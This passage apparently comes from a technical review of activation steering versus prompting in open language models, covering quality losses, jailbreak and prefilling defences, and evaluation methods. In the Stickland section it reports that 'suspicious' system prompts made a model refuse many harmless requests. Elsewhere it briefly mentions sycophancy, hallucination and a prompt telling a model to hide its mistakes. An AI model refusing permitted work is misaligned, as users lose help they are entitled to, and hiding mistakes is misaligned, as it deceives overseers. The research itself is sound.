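- **Target effect:** 0 if the concept is absent, 1 if it is partly present, and 2 if it is clearly present.
- **Relevance:** 0 if the answer has nothing to do with the question, 1 if the connection is slight, and 2 if it is clear.
- **Fluency:** 0 for unreadable or repetitive text, 1 for noticeable errors, and 2 for text with at most minor problems.

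Relevance and fluency are two of the eleven side effects. The others are scores on MMLU, MATH, IFEval, TruthfulQA and SuperGLUE (a test of language understanding), two measures of social bias, the share of harmful requests the model answers, and the share of harmless ones it refuses.

The table shows changes from the unsteered model for five of the methods, tested on 50 of the concepts with questions in English. Each method runs at the strength that gave it the best combination of the three scores.

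| Method | 2B: target effect | 2B: relevance | 2B: fluency | 9B: target effect | 9B: relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for each concept | +0.96 | −0.11 | −0.01 | +1.08 | −0.04 |
| One fixed prompt for all concepts | +0.77 | −0.30 | −0.02 | +1.45 | −0.51 |
| LoRA | +1.08 | −0.30 | −0.03 | +0.82 | −0.19 |
| A-PSR | +1.31 | −0.48 | −0.07 | +1.41 | −0.20 |
| Difference of means | +0.31 | −0.27 | −0.26 | +0.46 | −0.38 |

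A change of −0.11 in relevance could mean that about one answer in nine dropped by one step on the scale. The loss with A-PSR on the 2B model would correspond to a one-step drop in nearly one answer in two.

The difference of means is the simple steering vector described above. On the 2B model, it had a third of the prompt's effect and reduced relevance more than twice as much as the prompt did. A-PSR, a much more elaborate method, learns a direction for every layer and adjusts the strength for each token. It had a stronger effect than the prompt on both models, but it also reduced relevance more.

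SteerScope then divides each of the eleven side effects by the range of its scale, averages them, and plots the average against the target effect at every strength. On both models, no activation method had a stronger target effect than the concept-specific prompt without also having greater side effects. To check whether this depended on weighting the side effects equally, the researchers tried a million random sets of weights. In at least 99.8% of them, nothing beat the prompt on both target effect and side effects. When they drew weights concentrated on a few side effects, the figure was 89% for the 2B model and 92% for the 9B model.

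Prompting isn't the best choice for every purpose. The prompt gives a single level of effect, and a developer who needs a stronger effect may accept A-PSR's losses. The wording of the prompt also matters a lot. On the 9B model, the fixed prompt had the strongest effect in the table and the largest loss of relevance. That prompt included an instruction to bring in the concept even if the result made no sense, so part of the loss came from the model following it.

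The choice of target behaviour probably inflates the quality losses for every method. When the target is to keep mentioning tennis, a method that succeeds makes an answer about tax less relevant. A vector for brevity or honesty need not conflict with the question in this way.

Tests in one language can understate the loss of quality. The researchers made their vectors from English examples and then asked the questions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. On the 2B model, the target effect mostly carried over, but the loss of relevance grew from 0.27 to 0.61 for the difference of means and from 0.11 to 0.20 for the concept-specific prompt.

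Weak steering with some vectors raised the 2B model's MMLU score. When the researchers reversed those vectors, the gains disappeared or became losses. They conclude that some concepts are entangled with the skills that MMLU tests. A gain that disappears on reversal could also be chance, since they tried many methods and strengths, but chance is a less likely explanation when reversal causes a loss.

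### Auto Steer on MMLU questions

Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) tested Goodfire's commercial tool Auto Steer in *Mind the Performance Gap*. The user describes a behaviour in words, and the tool generates examples with and without it. It then uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many separate features, to find the features that distinguish the two sets and determine how much to change each one.

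The researchers tested 14 behaviours, such as being funny, concise or empathetic, on 171 MMLU questions, three from each subject. The models had to reason in writing before choosing an answer. GPT-4o mini then scored how coherent the reasoning was and how well it showed the behaviour, both on a five-point scale.

| Model | Measure | Unsteered | Prompt | Auto Steer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
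| Llama-8B | Accuracy | 64% | 66% | 46% | 53% |
| | Coherence | 4.57 | 4.63 | 2.24 | 2.52 |
| | Behaviour | 2.78 | 2.98 | 3.34 | 3.86 |
| Llama-70B | Accuracy | 86% | 87% | 73% | 79% |
| | Coherence | 4.95 | 4.95 | 3.89 | 4.41 |
| | Behaviour | 3.09 | 3.11 | 3.57 | 3.33 |

Auto Steer lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points on the smaller model and 12 on the larger one. The loss depended heavily on the target behaviour. On Llama-8B, accuracy stayed near 61% when the model was steered towards concise or diplomatic answers, but fell to 32% for funny answers and 25% for educational ones.

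Some of this loss may come from formatting errors. The models had to put their answer in a tag, and Sprejer and colleagues counted a missing tag as an error. They found that the tag was usually missing when the reasoning was incoherent, so the steered models probably lost more points this way than the others. They also report that coherent answers were more often correct, and infer that steering damages the reasoning as well as the wording. Missing tags would produce the same pattern even if the model had worked out the right answer, so they needed to report accuracy separately for tagged answers.

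The comparison with prompting is also weak because the prompt barely changed Llama-70B's behaviour, so it would be expected to leave answer quality unchanged. The prompt raised the behaviour score by only 0.02 points, while Auto Steer raised it by 0.48. The Llama-8B results are more informative, because adding the prompt to Auto Steer improved the behaviour, coherence and accuracy scores.

The study tested only one activation steering method, Auto Steer, at the default strength a customer would get. A lower strength might have kept most of the effect with a smaller loss of quality, and other methods might also do better. The 18-point loss therefore applies to Auto Steer at that setting, not to activation steering in general.

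### When a prompt costs as much or more

Prompts can also lower the quality of answers, as Ibrahim and colleagues' warm system prompt did for some models. Stickland and colleagues found a larger loss when they tried to make Llama-2-7B-chat harder to misuse. They tested the model with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round its safety training, and with prefilling, where the attacker writes the start of a harmful answer and the model continues it.

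The table includes two system prompts that told the model to be suspicious, and a version of the model trained with DPO partly on the data used to make the steering vector. KL-then-steer is a method for reducing the side effects of steering.

| Version of Llama-2-7B-chat | Successful jailbreaks | Successful prefilling | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20.3% | 92% | 6.53 |
| Suspicious prompt 1 | 11.6% | 90% | 3.54 |
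| Suspicious prompt 2 | 15.2% | 88% | 4.44 |
| DPO | 14.3% | 78% | 6.43 |
| Steered, strength 0.5 | 19.3% | 86% | 6.05 |
| Steered, strength 0.75 | 17.6% | 74% | 4.67 |
| KL-then-steer, strength 0.5 | 17.7% | 88% | 6.43 |
| KL-then-steer, strength 0.75 | 17.6% | 74% | 5.17 |

The suspicious prompts blocked more jailbreaks than steering did, but they lowered MT-Bench scores by two to three points because the model refused many harmless requests. They also did little against prefilling. DPO gave the best balance, so on this task a developer who could train the model had little reason to use an ordinary steering vector.

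Stolfo and colleagues found that steering and prompting lowered answer quality by similar amounts, but prompting was much better at producing the requested format. To measure quality, they had GPT-4o write five yes-or-no questions about each answer and counted the share that the answer passed. Steering towards a format, such as all lowercase, lowered quality slightly more than putting the instruction in the prompt. Steering alone produced the right format only about 30% of the time, up from 10%, compared with 60% to 90% for the written instruction, depending on the model. Combining the two produced the right format more often still in two of the four models. In a few cases, steering made a model repeat itself or write nonsense.

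### Training the model to tolerate steering

KL-then-steer, Stickland and colleagues' method, prepares the model before anyone steers it. It has three steps:

1. The developer makes many steering vectors from sentences about varied concepts, such as crime or anger.
2. The developer fine-tunes the model on ordinary questions while adding a randomly chosen vector at a random strength. The training minimises the KL divergence between the model's answers with the vector and the original model's answers without it.
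3. The developer steers the trained model with the vector for the intended behaviour.

Training a model to ignore steering vectors on harmless questions teaches it to answer ordinary requests as it would without steering. The vector still changes its answers to jailbreaks, which look very different from the training questions.

At a steering strength of 0.75, KL-then-steer blocked as many attacks as ordinary steering and raised the MT-Bench score from 4.67 to 5.17, recovering 0.50 of the 1.86 points lost to steering (27%). At 0.5, it recovered 0.38 of 0.48 points (79%), though MT-Bench is too small for that percentage to be precise. The same trained model also worked with a different vector that steers against sycophancy, which reduced the model's preference for user-suggested answers by 45%.

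A simpler option is to steer only when a request looks dangerous. Stickland and colleagues used a separate safety model, Llama Guard 2, to classify each request. It marked every MT-Bench question as safe, so the model answered all of them without steering. But it marked only 70% of the attack prompts as unsafe, so some protection was lost. Running the second model also doubled the memory required in this setup. This approach suits safety behaviours, but not a change of tone that should apply to every answer.

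### Steering during training

Persona vectors are steering vectors for character traits, such as sycophancy or a tendency to hallucinate (make things up). Developers can subtract the vector for an unwanted trait while the model answers. In preventative steering, they instead add the vector during fine-tuning and remove it afterwards. Because the vector already pushes the model towards the trait, fine-tuning shifts the weights less in that direction.

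Researchers compared the two approaches by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 facts about events after its original training. Ordinary fine-tuning raised its accuracy on these facts from about 6% to 93%, but also made it hallucinate more on other questions. A likely reason is that the model can't distinguish new facts from invented ones, so training it to state new facts also makes it more likely to state invented ones.

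Both approaches could bring hallucination back to its original level. At the strengths needed for that, accuracy on the new facts the training was meant to teach was 37% with steering after training and 79% with preventative steering. Steering after training also lowered the MMLU score substantially, while preventative steering hardly changed it. The comparison is fair because the two were matched on hallucination, and it strongly favours preventative steering. But preventative steering still lowered accuracy on the new facts by 14 points.

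Preventative steering may sometimes reduce general knowledge. One critic of the earlier persona-vector results pointed out that steering at a strength of 1.0 in the "evil" experiment lowered the trait's score from about 90% to 50%, but also lowered the MMLU score from about 58% to 50%. Later tests on harmless medical data found almost no effect on MMLU. The drop in MMLU therefore seems to depend on the trait and the training data, and a multiple-choice test could miss damage to written answers.

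### Steering only the tokens that need it

An ordinary steering vector changes every token's activation by the same amount, even for tokens that already show the behaviour. Herbster and colleagues tested two methods that leave those tokens unchanged. Both compare how far a token's activation lies along the steering direction (p) with the boundary (b) that best separates examples with and without the behaviour.

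The "target" method moves every token below the boundary to one fixed level. The "mirror" method moves it by an amount that depends on its distance from the boundary:

new p = p + 2k(b − p), if p is below b

With b = 2 and k = 1, a token at 1 moves to 3, a token at −1 moves to 5, and a token at 4 does not move. Tokens close to the boundary therefore move little.

The researchers gave Llama-3.3-70B a system prompt telling it to hide its mistakes or to dismiss users' feelings, so that there would be bad behaviour to correct. Another language model scored its honesty or compassion from 0 to 100. The MMLU scores come from ordinary questions, on which the unsteered model scored 82.2%.

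| Llama-3.3-70B | Honesty | MMLU with the honesty vector | Compassion | MMLU with the compassion vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious prompt, no steering | 24 | – | 25 | – |
| Ordinary steering | 75 | about 69% | 78 | about 75% |
| Target method | 77 | 65.8% | 75 | 78.3% |
| Mirror method | 62 | 78.9% | 71 | 82.1% |

The mirror method preserved MMLU scores best but had the weakest effect on both behaviours. The table doesn't show whether ordinary steering at a lower strength would have given the same honesty score of 62 with a similar MMLU loss. Results from Qwen3.6-27B are better evidence for the mirror method, which restored more compassion than ordinary steering (78 against 71), though less honesty (54 against 80).

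The target method lost 16 points on MMLU with the honesty vector. On Llama, neutral text falls near or below the honesty boundary, so the method kept correcting tokens that didn't need it. A developer can check for this before steering by measuring where neutral text falls relative to the boundary.

Ordinary steering towards compassion made answers more repetitive over long conversations, which tests of single answers would not show. The share of repeated four-word phrases within an answer rose from about 4% to 18% over ten turns, but it stayed stable with the mirror method.

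These experiments also show why a developer might choose steering despite its drawbacks. Here the system prompt causes the problem, so adding another instruction may not help. The same honesty vector also worked on a model that fine-tuning had misaligned, raising its score on the MASK honesty test from 46% to 79% with the target method and 75% with the mirror method. Steering added no measurable time per token.

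### Forecasting the side effects

Side effects occur even when the text stays fluent. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* limited each vector to strengths that did not cause broken text, and found that steering one behaviour significantly changed 22 to 33 others on average, depending on the model. The median change was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a scale from 1 to 4.

Many vectors make answers either more elaborate or more terse, whatever their intended target, and this pattern accounts for about 64% of the variation in these effects. For example, a developer who steers for initiative may also get longer explanations.

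Developers sometimes look for side effects by checking whether two steering vectors point in similar directions. This similarity explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. It is the same whichever of the two behaviours is steered, but the side effects often differ. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours that affected each other, 18% to 26% had effects that ran in opposite directions in this way.

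The researchers' own forecast uses only text from the unsteered model. They train a probe, r, for each behaviour, which estimates from the activations at a later layer how strongly the text shows that behaviour. They also fit a matrix, W, that predicts those later activations from the ones at the steered layer. For a steering vector v,

forecast effect = (Wv) · r

W maps the change to the later layer, and the dot product measures whether the result points towards or away from the behaviour. For the side effects it ranked largest, the method correctly predicted whether the behaviour would increase or decrease in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction.

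The forecast can help a developer decide which of 67 behaviours to test first, but it can't replace testing, because it is wrong about a quarter of the time and doesn't give the size of the loss. The scores it predicts come from a language model, and human raters reproduced that model's ordering on only four of 15 main behaviours, so people should check any behaviour that matters.

### From small open models to deployed ones

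All of these results come from open models with 2 billion to 70 billion parameters. Outside researchers usually can't steer leading commercial models, because the companies don't give access to the activations.

Larger models seem to lose less quality when steered. A-PSR's loss of relevance fell from 0.48 on the 2B model to 0.20 on the 9B model, while its effect on the target increased slightly. Auto Steer lowered Llama-70B's accuracy by 12 points instead of 18, with almost as much change in behaviour. But the trend isn't reliable, since steering with the simple difference of means reduced relevance more on the larger Gemma model, and Herbster and colleagues could still reduce a 70-billion-parameter model to guessing.

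The size of the loss therefore differs between models, and so do the best settings. The best layer for steering was 29% to 40% of the way through Llama-3.3-70B and about halfway through Qwen3.6-27B. Prompting is more likely to keep its advantage on other models, because stronger models generally follow instructions better. In SteerScope, the concept-specific prompt had a larger effect and a smaller loss of relevance on the 9B model than on the 2B one. It is still a guess that this holds for deployed models, and their developers would have to test it.

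### What to plot

Almost any steering method can look good or bad if it is tested at only one strength. The evaluator should test each method across the full range of strengths, from zero to the point where the text becomes incoherent, and plot a curve for each, with the target effect on the horizontal axis and one measure of quality loss on the vertical axis. The vertical gap between two curves shows how much more quality one method loses for the same effect.

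Suppose a prompt raises the target score by 1.0 and lowers relevance by 0.1, while a steering vector at its default strength raises the target score by 1.3 and lowers relevance by 0.5. These two results alone don't show which method is better, because the target gains differ. If the vector lowers relevance by 0.3 at a strength that raises the target score by 1.0, it loses 0.2 points more relevance than the prompt for the same gain. If it lowers relevance by only 0.05 at that strength, it is the better choice for a gain of 1.0, and the larger loss at default strength comes from pushing the target score higher.

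An evaluator should also test prompts at several strengths, from a mild suggestion to a strict order, as Shi and colleagues did for warmth. Two further comparisons help explain a loss in quality. Steering with a random vector of the same length shows how much damage any change of that size would do, and fine-tuning a model on the examples used to make the vector shows whether training would have reduced quality less.

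Evaluators should plot each side effect separately, because an average can hide a large one. In SteerScope, A-PSR's eleven side effects on the 2B model averaged 0.11 of the scale, but its loss of relevance on the 50 concepts in the table was 0.24 of the scale (0.48 points out of 2). At a minimum, evaluators should plot the accuracy of written answers, relevance, fluency, refusals of harmless requests, and the share of answers that are unreadable or lack a usable final answer.

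After choosing a strength from the plots, the evaluator should measure its effect and costs again on new prompts.
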